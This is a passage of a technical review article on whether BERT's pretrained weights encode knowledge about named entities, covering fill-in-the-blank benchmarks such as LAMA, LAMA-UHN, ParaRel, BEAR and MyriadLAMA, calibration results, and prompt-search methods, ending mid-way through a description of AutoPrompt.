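# Entity Knowledge in BERT: What Pretrained Language Models Encode and What Entity Classifiers Add

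## BERT, named entities and the meaning of "encoding knowledge"

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in October 2018 and that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). A Transformer is the type of neural network that nearly all current language models use. BERT takes in a passage and turns every word into a vector (a list of numbers), which other programs use to sort reviews, answer questions about a document or pick out the names in a news story. It does not hold conversations or write essays. It is tiny compared with the models of 2026, but researchers still use it widely, and many papers have studied what it learned because Google published the weights.

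Part of that literature is about named entities, meaning particular people, places, organisations, works and things. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles, and on one other small task. Neither task specifically involves entities, but BERT still correctly completes many sentences about birthplaces, native languages and manufacturers. Whether it therefore knows something about those people and products depends on how it arrives at its answers and on what counts as knowledge.

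### How BERT fills in a blank

BERT first splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into fragments. For each word, a greedy algorithm takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches what remains (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, 2020). For example, it splits the name of the French actor Jean Marais into "Jean", "Mara" and "is" (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, *E-BERT*, 2019).

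Each piece then becomes a vector of 768 numbers in BERT-base or 1,024 in BERT-large. BERT looks up one vector for the piece, one for its position in the passage and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to, and adds the three together. At this point, "Charles" has the same vector in every sentence, apart from differences due to position.

BERT's layers add context to these vectors. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters; BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million. Each layer starts with self-attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from every position in the passage, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. In a sentence about Charles Darwin and the *Beagle*, the vector at "Charles" can take in information from "Darwin" and "Beagle" in the first layer, and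 more in the next. The vector for a piece at a given layer is called its hidden state. BERT is called bidirectional because it uses context from both sides, whereas GPT models use only the context to the left.

To fill a blank, BERT takes the last hidden state at the blank's position, $h$, and its output layer computes a score $s_w(h)$ for every piece $w$ in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

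$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{s_w(h)}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_v(h)}}$$

The sum runs over all the pieces in the vocabulary, so BERT can only predict word pieces. It can assign a probability to the string "Florence", but its output layer has no separate entries for the Italian city and a woman of that name.

Training adjusts the weights to improve these probabilities. Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words, 800 million from books and the rest from English Wikipedia. They kept only Wikipedia's running text and dropped its lists, tables and headers, so any birthplace BERT learned there came from prose. For each passage, the procedure chooses 15% of the pieces at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol, swaps 10% for a random piece and leaves the last 10% unchanged, and BERT has to predict the original piece at every chosen position. Devlin and colleagues used this mixture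 because the mask symbol never appears when people later adapt BERT to other tasks, and they wanted to reduce this mismatch. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability BERT gave the right piece. Alongside this masked-language-model training, BERT learned to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text.

BERT can pick up facts only as a by-product of learning to fill in missing words. A model that must restore "Florence" in a sentence about Dante's birth will do better if its weights somehow link Dante to Florence, so training favours that link. Training equally favours any other regularity that helps predict what is missing, including regularities that are not facts. For instance, Italian-sounding names tend to appear with the word "Italian", and learning this pattern helps whether or not the weights hold anything about the person named.

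### Entities, mentions and knowledge bases

An entity here is a particular person, place, organisation, work or thing with an entry in a knowledge base, which is a structured store of facts. A mention is the words in a text that refer to an entity. Most large knowledge bases are graphs in which entities are the nodes and each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. *Neural Entity Linking* (Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2020) gives the example (John Lennon, occupation, singer). Wikidata, the public knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, gives every item its own identifier because different items can share a name. For example, "Elvis Presley" is the label of both Q303, the singer, and Q610926, one of his albums.

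BERT has no entity identifiers like Q303. Poerner and colleagues state formally that the set of word pieces and the set of entities have no member in common. *Entities as Experts* (Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues, 2020) uses Charles Darwin as an example. BERT must build a representation of the naturalist from "Charles" and "Darwin", words that also appear in other names, such as the Charles River and Darwin City. Even the full name is ambiguous, since the naturalist had an uncle called Charles Darwin, a medical student who died in 1778, and a suburb in Australia's Northern Territory has the same name. Meanwhile, "the father of natural selection" refers to the naturalist without using either word. In response, Févry and colleagues built a model that stores a separate learned vector for each of a million entities, whereas BERT has only its general-purpose weights.

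Names thus fail in two directions, and Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, put a number on each. Ambiguity is one mention fitting several entities, as "Oxford" fits a city and a university. They measure it by the entropy of the mention's possible referents,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the mention's occurrences that refer to entity $i$. A name that splits evenly between two entities scores about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). One that means the same thing 99 times in 100 scores below 0.06, and it would take little skill to get that one right. Variability is one entity having several mentions. The Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia also appears in text as "Taugrés", and Sakata and colleagues score such cases by how many letters one would have to change to get from one name to the other.

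Only context can resolve an ambiguous name, and a Transformer adds context to the name's vector layer by layer. Sakata and colleagues observed this in Llama-2 7B, which is newer and much larger than BERT and processes text from left to right. Its vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at the input but have separated by the eighth layer.

### Knowing who, and knowing what about them

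Identity knowledge is knowing which entity a mention refers to in its context. *Investigating Entity Knowledge in BERT with Simple Neural End-To-End Entity Linking* (Broscheit, 2020) quotes a Wikipedia sentence, "The first Thor was all about introducing Asgard". Recognizing that "Thor" here refers to a film, not the god or the comic-book hero, takes identity knowledge.

Relational knowledge is knowledge of facts about an entity. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) give the example of the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence). In their LAMA test, a model counts as knowing this fact if it can fill the gap in "Dante was born in ____". This deliberately modest definition is based on behaviour, and the result depends on how the sentence is worded. Petroni and colleagues found that other wordings did better or worse, and they treat their results as a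 lower bound on what a model knows.

A model could have either kind of knowledge without the other. For example, Scott Young is the name of both a Welsh footballer and a writer. A model might learn to tell them apart because the surrounding words differ, with goals and transfers in one set of texts and publishers in the other. It could sort every mention correctly without encoding where either man was born. Another model might complete "Michael Jordan plays ____" with "basketball" just as readily in an article about the mathematician Michael Jordan. That model has linked a true fact about the basketball player to the name rather than to the person.

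The second failure is a practical problem when building a knowledge base from a language model. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) describes software that asks a model for facts about one entity at a time and stores the answers. If it stores them by name alone, facts about the different things called Paris end up in one entry. The remedy is to give each entity an identifier and a description, and to include the description in the question so that the model answers about the right Paris. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024), a study of large language models, also treats the two abilities separately. It tests how well models resolve an ambiguous name from the prompt, and then whether models that have resolved it can check their own answers about the entity.

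The usual tests of BERT each cover one side of this distinction, so a high score on one is weak evidence about the other. "Dante was born in ____" supplies a name and almost no context, so it tests relational knowledge and mostly assumes that the name's referent is clear. Working out which Thor a sentence is about requires only the facts needed to tell the candidates apart.

BERT may also give a right answer without either kind of knowledge. Poerner and colleagues found that it correctly gives French as Jean Marais's native language, but gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. This makes the first answer look less impressive, since the name "Jean" alone would be enough to produce it.

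### Entity linking

Entity linking, the standard task for identity knowledge, is much older than BERT. It means finding the mentions of entities in a text and matching each to its entry in a knowledge base, though some writers use the term only for the matching and assume the mentions are already marked. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *LELA*, illustrate the task with the sentence "France hosted the 2024 Olympics in Paris" and a small knowledge base in which Paris is either the French capital or an 1897 novel by Émile Zola.

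A conventional system works in three steps. Mention detection finds the stretches of text that might refer to something, here "France" and "Paris". Candidate generation shortlists entries for each mention, because a knowledge base may have millions of entries, too many to examine closely. Disambiguation then compares the mention, in its context, with each candidate and picks one. Commonly the system computes a vector for the mention and one for each candidate, then picks the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with the mention's. Haffoudhi and colleagues instead use a large language model to make the final choice by reasoning over ten candidates.

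Later steps can't correct early mistakes. In one benchmark that draws on fan-written wikis, the supplied candidate lists contain the right entity for only 68% of the test mentions, so even a system that always chose correctly from the lists would miss the other 32%. Nicknames are hard for the same reason, since the spelling of "Big Blue" gives no clue that it means IBM. Some mentions also have no counterpart in the knowledge base. In a benchmark on job skills that Haffoudhi and colleagues used, this was true of 813 of the 1,824 test mentions, and the correct output for them was "none".

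*Unified Examination of Entity Linking in Absence of Candidate Sets* (2024) notes that a few methods, including Broscheit's and Févry's, skip the short list and treat every entity as a candidate for every mention. Broscheit went further and combined all three entity-linking steps in a single layer on top of BERT, which scores every entity for every token.

### Reading knowledge out of BERT

A readout is any procedure that turns a model's internal state into an answer. BERT's output layer is a readout that needs no further training. Other readouts must be trained, and it matters whether BERT's own weights change during that training. Researchers can freeze BERT, which keeps its pretrained weights fixed while they train the new part, or fine-tune it, which trains those weights along with the new part. Devlin and colleagues designed BERT with fine-tuning in mind. In their approach, one replaces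 the output layer with a new one that suits the task and continues training the whole model on labelled examples.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to see what it can predict from them. Sakata and colleagues trained a linear one to name the entity from the hidden state at its mention. Petroni and colleagues also call LAMA a "probe", but LAMA is a set of questions and involves no training. An entity classifier is an added layer that scores every entity in a fixed list for each token. On frozen BERT it does the same job as a probe, but it can be very large. Broscheit's longer list had about 700,000 entities, which at 768 weights each requires nearly 540 million weights, roughly five times as many as BERT-base has.

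Do BERT's pretrained weights contain knowledge about entities? And when an entity classifier names entities correctly, does it expose knowledge BERT already had, or did it learn that knowledge in training? Broscheit argues that it exposes BERT's knowledge because, with BERT frozen, the classifier can only tell apart entities to which BERT already gives distinct vectors. This is true, but the classifier learned which vectors belong to which entity from millions of Wikipedia passages, and that pairing is stored in its own weights. The vectors might also differ for reasons other than entity knowledge, such as different nearby words.

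Researchers have studied these questions in several ways. Fill-in-the-blank tests check facts using BERT's output layer, with no additional training. Trained prompts replace the hand-written question with wording optimised by an algorithm, and repeating the procedure on a model with random weights shows how much the prompt itself contributes. Comparisons of entity classifiers on frozen and fine-tuned BERT measure how much comes from pretraining and how much further training adds. Theoretical work on probing addresses what can be concluded when a trained readout succeeds. Transfer tests check whether extra entity training improves BERT on other tasks, such as question answering or translation. Some researchers examine layers, the geometry of hidden states and single neurons to locate entity information. Others compare what a probe can recover with what the model outputs when prompted directly.

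## Fill-in-the-blank tests of BERT's own output layer

A fill-in-the-blank test involves no further training, so a correct answer must come from BERT's pretrained weights and the words of the prompt. Most of the debate over these tests is about how much of the answer was already in the prompt.

### LAMA

Nearly all the later tests build on LAMA (Language Model Analysis) or react to it. Petroni and colleagues assembled it from four collections of facts. T-REx supplies most of the questions about entities, with 34,039 Wikidata facts across 41 relations such as "capital of" and "manufacturer", and at most 1,000 facts per relation. Google-RE adds 5,527 facts about places of birth, dates of birth and places of death, extracted by hand from Wikipedia. ConceptNet contributes 11,458 common-sense facts, such as "Ravens can ____". For the smallest collection, they rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD,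 a question-answering benchmark, as statements. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ____."

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" tests facts from T-REx and Google-RE using one handwritten template per relation, such as "X was born in Y". The subject replaces X and a blank replaces Y. The test includes only facts whose answer is a single token. Longer answers would need a search procedure, and the score would then partly depend on its settings, such as how many tokens to generate and how to compare short answers with long ones. Every model chooses from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, because a larger vocabulary makes it harder to rank the correct token first.

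The score is precision at k (P@k), which is 1 for a fact if the right answer is among the model's k most likely tokens and 0 otherwise. Petroni and colleagues averaged these values within each relation and then across relations, so a relation with 200 facts counts as much as one with 1,000. When a subject had several right answers in the data, they removed the others from the ranking before scoring the one under test.

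On T-REx, BERT-base ranked the right answer first 31.1% of the time and BERT-large 32.3%. The figures were 9.8% and 10.5% on Google-RE, 15.6% and 19.2% on ConceptNet, and 14.1% and 17.4% on the SQuAD questions. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% on T-REx and 4.4% on Google-RE, about ten and six points below BERT-large. A stronger comparison was a relation extractor, a program that extracts facts from sentences. Petroni and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia sentences that express the tested facts, plus generous help in matching names to entities, and it scored 33.8% on T-REx and 7.6% on Google-RE. BERT did about as well without being given those sentences, which led Petroni and colleagues to suggest that language models might one day be an alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text.

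BERT-large's scores varied widely between relations. It got 74.5% on the two T-REx relations where each subject has one object and vice versa, such as "capital of". On relations where both sides can have many partners, it got 24.3%, barely above the 22.0% from always giving the most common answer. It got 1.4% on dates of birth.

Petroni and colleagues also compared BERT with DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia for relevant articles and extracts an answer from them. On the 305 SQuAD questions, DrQA ranked the right answer first 37.5% of the time, more than twice as often as BERT-large. The gap was much smaller when the right answer only had to be in the top ten, where BERT-large scored 57.1% and DrQA 63.5%. This is impressive for a model that cannot look anything up, but ten attempts at a one-word answer is generous, especially as BERT-large usually predicts words of the right type even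 when it is wrong. On T-REx, the right answer was also among BERT's top ten about 60% of the time, so BERT often has some information about a fact even when it ranks another word first.

### Are the scores a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues treat LAMA scores as a lower bound on the facts a language model encodes, because a badly worded prompt can fail to retrieve a fact the model does encode. They compare this to a user querying a conventional knowledge base for "is-working-for" and getting nothing back because the relation is stored as "works-for".

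BERT can lose points on LAMA because of how a question is worded or how its expected answer is spelled. BERT-base scores 0.0% on the 966 questions about nationality, according to Poerner and colleagues' results for individual relations. One of these prompts is "Harumi Inoue is a ____ citizen", and the expected answer is "Japan". English calls for "Japanese" there, so the score is almost certainly zero because of the prompt. BERT-large completes "Gordon Scholes is a member of the ____ political party" with "Labour", which counts as wrong because the expected answer is "Labor".

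BERT's score on these tests is a lower bound on its knowledge only if its right answers come from knowledge. Petroni and colleagues noted that BERT could have learned which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts. They also found that BERT-large did better on facts whose object appears often in its training text, but not on facts whose subject appears often. If BERT were recalling facts about individual subjects, one would expect it to do better on the people and places it has read more about. The result fits better with BERT often picking a common answer that suits the prompt.

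### Names that give the answer away

BERT seems to have wrongly guessed the native language of several French-speaking actors from their names. Poerner and colleagues found that, besides its error on Daniel Ceccaldi, BERT-base gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. Guessing this way still scores well on LAMA, because people with Italian-sounding names usually do speak Italian.

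To see how much of BERT's score depends on helpful names, Poerner and colleagues used two filters to delete the questions that contain them. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

The string-match filter deletes every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, ignoring capitalization. For example, it deletes "Apple Watch is produced by ____" and "Fiat Multipla is produced by ____". It removes 12% of all questions, but 81% of those about manufacturers and 75% of those about what something is named after.

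The person-name filter targets hints like "Jean". It applies to seven relations, covering nationality, languages, and places of birth and death, and it uses BERT's own associations to decide what counts as a hint:

1. Split the person's name at the spaces, so that "Jean Marais" becomes "Jean" and "Marais".
2. Give BERT the prompt "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____", and then the same prompt for "Marais". For nationality or birthplace, the prompt has "country" or "city" in place of "language".
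3. If the right answer to the original question is among BERT's top three completions for either part of the name, delete the question.

French is a likely completion for "Jean", so the filter removed the question about Jean Marais's native language. It removed 58% of the native-language questions and 56% of the nationality questions.

On Google-RE and T-REx combined, BERT-base scored 29.2% before filtering, 22.3% after the string-match filter and 20.2% after the person-name filter was added. BERT-large went from 30.6% to 24.6% to 23.0%. The person-name filter has little effect on these averages because it affects only seven of the 44 relations, but it lowers scores sharply on those seven. BERT-base fell from 72.2% to 45.8% on native language, and from 14.9% to 5.9% on Google-RE's places of birth. The string-match filter lowered scores even more where it applied, taking BERT-base from 85.6%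 to 31.4% on manufacturers and from 61.6% to 5.0% on what things are named after.

The questions that remain after filtering may concern more obscure entities, but they are not much harder for a model that has information about the entity and no name to go on. When Poerner and colleagues replaced the name in BERT's input with a vector for the entity, learned separately from Wikipedia, the score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% after filtering.

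About two-thirds of BERT-base's original score survives both filters. BERT-base still gets 74.8% on "capital of", 67.1% on which organisation something belongs to and 52.9% on official languages, which are hard to explain by how a name looks. The person-name filter is also biased against BERT, because it deletes questions that BERT can answer by guessing, even if it also knows the fact, as it may well for Jean Marais.

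Neither filter removes the shortcut of guessing the most common answer. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR* that the answer to T-REx's questions about continents is Antarctica 72% of the time, because Wikidata lists many small Antarctic islands. A program that always answered "Antarctica" would do far better than BERT-base, which gets 25.1% of those questions right after filtering.

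### Changing the wording

If BERT stored facts as a knowledge base does, it should give the same answer when asked for the same fact in two different ways. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with ParaRel, a collection of 328 prompts covering 38 of the T-REx relations, with two to 20 prompts for each. They started with LAMA's prompts, added the valid paraphrases from an earlier automatic collection, looked for more in Wikipedia and wrote the rest themselves. Graduate students checked a sample of the pairs and agreed that 95.5% were paraphrases.

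They made the task easier than LAMA's by restricting BERT to plausible answers. For a question about a birthplace, it could choose only among the places that are correct for someone in the data. They then took every pair of prompts for a relation and counted how often BERT gave the same answer to both, right or wrong. This part of the study covers the 31 relations in which each subject has one correct object.

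When two prompts expressed the same relation in different words, BERT-base gave matching answers 58.5% of the time and BERT-large 61.1%. For example, BERT-large correctly completes "Adriaan Pauw was born in ____" with Amsterdam, but completes "Adriaan Pauw is native to ____" with Madagascar and "Adriaan Pauw is a ____-born person" with Luxembourg. Its consistency varies widely by relation, with 92% for "capital of" and 44% for "owned by". Even when two prompts used the same key words and grammar and differed only in details such as tense or word order, BERT-large gave different answers about one time in five.

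BERT-base's score on the same facts depends on how correct answers are counted. With LAMA's original prompts, it was right 45.8% of the time. The figure falls to 27.0% if a fact counts only when every prompt for it produces the right answer, and rises to 63.0% if one successful prompt is enough. A baseline that ignores the subject and always chooses the most common answer is perfectly consistent and scores 23.1%, so BERT-base is only slightly better than this baseline under the strictest definition. The loosest definition can overstate what BERT-base knows, because each extra prompt is another chance to be right by luck.

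Elazar and colleagues then tried to train the inconsistency away. They wrote $Q_n$ for BERT's probabilities over the plausible answers when it sees prompt $n$, and added a penalty for every pair of prompts that led to different probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{n<m} \big[ D_{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n) \big]$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They trained BERT-base on three relations with this penalty, alongside ordinary fill-in-the-blank training on the same prompts, and tested it on 25 other relations. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts that BERT got right under every prompt rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Because the training included none of the tested relations, it is unlikely to have taught BERT those facts. Some of the original failures therefore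 probably came from how BERT handled the prompt, which supports the lower-bound argument. The improvement was modest, though, and did not carry over to answering SQuAD questions.

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Kassner and Schütze compared prompts such as "Birds can ____" with negations such as "Birds cannot ____", which reverse the meaning by changing one word. Elazar and colleagues summarize the result by saying that models tend to produce both a fact and its negation. Kassner and Schütze also tested misprimed prompts, which put a misleading word before the question, as in "Talk? Birds can ____". This easily drew the models away from the right answer. Both results suggest that the output layer responds strongly to nearby words and only weakly to the meaning of the sentence. A model with this weakness can still have stored the link between birds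 and flying, but it can't reliably use that link to answer a question. A correct completion is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that BERT would treat the sentence as true.

### Ranking whole statements

LAMA's single-token rule limits which entities it can cover. The case-sensitive version of BERT splits "Togo" into "To" and "go", so LAMA cannot use Togo as an answer. This version splits the names of 32% of the 194 UN member states, and RoBERTa, a later model with a different vocabulary, splits 88%. Comparisons between models are also awkward because each has its own list of single-token names, and a model that reads only from left to right cannot use words after the blank.

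BEAR, the test that Wiland and colleagues built, avoids these problems by turning each question into a multiple choice. For the capital of Uganda it writes out "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu" and so on, and checks which complete statement the model finds most likely. An autoregressive model, meaning one like GPT that predicts each token from those before it, assigns a probability to a whole sentence as a matter of course. BERT does not, so Wiland and colleagues use a substitute called the pseudo log-likelihood:

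$$\mathrm{PLL}(x) = \sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

This test hides one token $x_t$ at a time, takes the probability BERT assigns to it given the rest of the sentence, $x_{\setminus t}$, and sums the log probabilities. When the hidden token is part of a longer word, the test also hides the pieces that follow it in that word. Otherwise "so" would be easy to guess in "souvenir" with "uven" and "ir" still visible, and long names would get an unfair advantage.

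Scoring the whole statement worked significantly better than scoring only the answer tokens. A likely reason is that the total also reflects how well BERT predicts "Uganda" when "Kampala" is already in the sentence, so evidence for the fact can come from either direction.

BEAR has 7,731 questions across 60 relations. In 46 relations, several subjects can share an answer, and the model chooses from five to 25 options. In the other 14, each answer belongs to one subject, and there are 60 options. Every answer is correct equally often within a relation, so a model can't score well by always guessing one answer, such as Antarctica. Wiland and colleagues dropped subjects whose names resemble the answer, relations where a subject has several right answers, and facts that change quickly. They favoured well-known entities that might also appear in a model's training text outside Wikipedia. Each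 relation has three templates, and the score is the average over them.

On BEAR, BERT-base got 18.4% of answers right and BERT-large got 19.9%, compared with 4.7% for random choice. On the 14 one-to-one relations, BERT-base got 15.0%, compared with 1.7% for random choice. BERT therefore knows some facts, since it scored well above chance on a test that closes several of LAMA's loopholes and does not reward guessing common answers. But it still got most answers wrong, even about well-known entities.

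BEAR only partly prevents models from using names to guess answers. Its filter compares the spelling of the subject with the spelling of the answer, so it catches "Apple Watch" but not a personal name like "Ceccaldi", which can still make some countries or cities look more plausible than others. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, show how much the choice of wrong options matters for this. They trained autoregressive models on English and then on Persian, and tested them with five possible answers per fact. They either drew the wrong options at random from the other answers for the same relation or chose options close to the truth, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. The models did much worse with the close options, because associating a Persian name with Iran no longer helped. BEAR draws its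 options from the whole pool of answers for a relation, which is nearer to the random condition, though with up to 25 options some will usually be close.

### BERT beside autoregressive models

BEAR allows a direct comparison between BERT-type models, which researchers call masked models, and autoregressive ones. These are some of the scores that Wiland and colleagues measured:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Correct on BEAR |
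|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | autoregressive | 137 million | 13.5% |
| OPT-125m | autoregressive | 125 million | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | masked | 125 million | 16.4% |
| BERT-base | masked | 109 million | 18.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | autoregressive | 355 million | 19.0% |
| BERT-large | masked | 335 million | 19.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 355 million | 21.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | autoregressive | 1.6 billion | 26.2% |
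| Llama 2 7B | autoregressive | 7 billion | 62.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | autoregressive | 13 billion | 66.9% |

Masked models do slightly better than causal models of the same size. Wiland and colleagues suggest that models may learn facts better when they use context from both sides. But the models were also trained on different texts, and most of BERT's came from Wikipedia. BEAR takes its facts from Wikidata, and the BEAR paper acknowledges that this probably still favours models trained on Wikipedia. The masked models' advantage is too small to tell these explanations apart.

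Model size matters far more. Llama 2 7B has more than 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base and answers over three times as many questions correctly. It is also less sensitive to wording in at least some cases. When the template changed from "The capital of X is Y" to one about where the government has its seat, BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80%, while the accuracy of the Llama 2 models did not fall.

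Newer models with fewer than a billion parameters score at most a few points higher than BERT-large on the BEAR questions. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, ran these questions with five templates per relation instead of three. ModernBERT-large, a much more recent masked model about the size of BERT-large, got 22.0% right, against 19.3% for BERT-large. The autoregressive Qwen3.5-0.8B got 21.6% with over twice as many parameters, and the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 got 15.5%. Larger models score much higher, with 51.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and 62.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

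### A hundred wordings per relation

MyriadLAMA varies the wording of its prompts much more than ParaRel does. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, started from the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, which already excludes questions whose names help give away the answer. They wrote five quite different templates for each of the 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times and removed the poor ones by hand, which left 100 per relation. They also added alternative names for the subjects and accepted alternative names for the answers, such as "UK" and "Britain". This produced nearly 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 subject-relation pairs.

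BELIEF, the scoring method for these prompts, picks one prompt at random for each pair, computes the accuracy, and repeats this 50,000 times. This gives an average accuracy and a spread, which shows how much the score depends on which wording is picked. BELIEF also measures how often two prompts for the same fact lead to the same answer, and whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

BERT-base averaged 11.0%, and the best and worst draws were 15 points apart. With LAMA-UHN's single prompt per relation, the same model scored 24.0%. This is higher than the 20.2% that Poerner and colleagues found, but Zhao and colleagues used the version of BERT that ignores capital letters and left out Google-RE. Two prompts for the same fact led to the same answer 17% of the time, compared with 58.5% in ParaRel. Much of this gap arises because ParaRel restricts BERT to plausible answers and uses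 prompts that are much more alike.

As with ParaRel, the result depends heavily on the scoring method. Choosing the best prompt for each relation raises BERT-base's score from 11.0% to 42.5%. Counting a fact as known if any of its prompts works raises it to 62.1%, which Zhao and colleagues treat as an approximate upper limit on the facts a model contains. This limit is probably too generous for BERT, because some prompts push a model towards a particular answer whatever the subject is. When meaningless filler replaced the subject, the word "science" got an average probability of 8% across the templates for "instance of", but 53% with "Y contains X as one of its elements". Among a hundred templates with different biases, one may well favour the right answer by chance, even if BERT encodes nothing about the subject. The 42.5% is less affected by this, because a single prompt has to work across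 a whole relation. However, the prompt is still chosen after seeing the results, which is also a problem with algorithms that search for good prompts.

Llama 2 7B averaged 33.9% on the same questions when the prompt only told it to fill the blank in one word, and 66.2% when the prompt also included four solved examples in the same template. Llama 3 8B went from 34.3% to 72.7%. These scores are not strictly comparable with BERT's, because an autoregressive model gets credit if the right answer appears anywhere in the text it generates, whereas BERT must rank the right token first. The gap is too large for this difference in scoring to explain all of it. It shrinks when counting facts that at least one prompt can extract, to 81.5% for Llama 2 7B without examples and 62.1% for BERT-base. Much of the larger models' advantage on this test therefore comes from responding well to an unfamiliar prompt.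 Masked models such as BERT and autoregressive models such as Llama also differ in which facts they get right. On average, only 47% of the facts that a model of one type got right were also answered correctly by a model of the other type, compared with 69% among the BERT models.

### Does BERT's confidence mean anything?

BERT could be a useful source of facts even at 20% accuracy if its probabilities showed which answers to trust. On T-REx, Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large's top answer was more likely to be correct when the model gave it a higher probability. But this correlation is not enough to show that the model is well calibrated, which would mean, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

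Kissling and colleagues used BEAR's questions to test how closely confidence matches accuracy in eight masked and 21 autoregressive models. They converted the scores of the competing statements into probabilities that sum to one and took the highest as the model's confidence. Then they sorted the answers by confidence, split them into 20 equal groups and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 45 percentage points for BERT-base, almost all of it overconfidence, and 8 points for the autoregressive Gemma 7B.

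Gemma 7B also answers far more questions correctly, so they compared masked and autoregressive models with similar accuracy, for example pairing BERT-base (18.1%) with GPT-2 medium (18.4%). This time they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. They measured confidence more cautiously, as the top answer's probability minus the runner-up's. BERT-base scored 0.276 and GPT-2 medium 0.179, and the autoregressive model also did better in the other five pairs. Neither score is good, since giving every BERT-base answer an 18% chance of being right would score about 0.15.

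Confidence became more reliable when Kissling and colleagues averaged it over the five wordings, counting a wording as zero if it led to a different answer. This cut BERT-base's gap from 45 points to 22, which is still large. For BERT, agreement between paraphrases therefore gives information about which answers to trust that the probability from a single prompt does not.

Kissling and colleagues blame the poor calibration of masked models mainly on the pseudo log-likelihood. BERT was not trained to give probabilities to whole sentences, so the sum in the formula above may rank statements well enough without being a sensible measure of confidence. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Zhao and colleagues used BERT's ordinary probability for the blank, which is what its training optimized, and still found that BERT-base's confidence was 22 points higher than its accuracy on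 average. BERT learned to predict missing words in running text, where the surrounding sentences usually narrow down the answer, and a bare question about an obscure person gives it much less context.

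## Trained prompts and random-model controls

BERT completes "DirectX is developed by ____" with "Intel", but it correctly completes "____ released the DirectX" with "Microsoft". Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) use this example in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* to show that a poor prompt can hide a fact that a model has stored. BERT may have learned the fact from sentences worded very differently from the test question. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that newer models, including frontier models, are also sensitive to phrasing. Rewording only the wrong options in a multiple-choice test cut the accuracy of small modern models by 12 to 13%.

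Better prompts should therefore give a better estimate of the knowledge BERT encodes, and several groups wrote programs to find them. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) describes around ten methods that change the prompt but not the model's weights. By 2021 such methods had raised BERT-base's score on LAMA's T-REx questions from 31.1% to 48.6%. But these programs choose prompts using facts with known answers, and a prompt can pick up patterns from those facts, so a right answer may come from the prompt rather than from BERT.

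### Three ways to find a better prompt

LPAQA, the method of Jiang and colleagues, collects candidate prompts from Wikipedia and from machine translation. It finds Wikipedia sentences that contain both names in a known fact, such as Barack Obama and Hawaii, and keeps the words between them, which gives "X was born in Y". In "The capital of France is Paris", only "is" falls between the names, so LPAQA also uses a grammatical parser to extract the phrase that connects them. It gets paraphrases by translating a prompt into German and back in many ways. It then tests up to 40 candidates per relation on about 950 Wikidata facts that are not in LAMA and picks the most accurate.

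Small changes in wording sometimes had a large effect. "X who converted to Y" scored 60 points higher than "X is affiliated with the Y religion", and changing "plays in" to "plays at" added 23 points on questions about playing positions. Averaged over all relations, the best single prompts scored 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many prompts scored 39.6%.

Jiang and colleagues also computed a stricter average in which each distinct answer counts equally, however many questions share it. By this measure, the prompts that had scored 34.1% and the handwritten ones both scored 22.8%, so the three extra points had come from answers that occur often.

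Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped the requirement that a prompt make sense to people. Their template consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. The triggers all start as mask symbols, and the program improves them one at a time. It runs a batch of practice facts through BERT and computes the gradient of the right answers' log probability with respect to one trigger's input vector, which is the direction in which a small change to that vector would help most. It then scores every token in the vocabulary by

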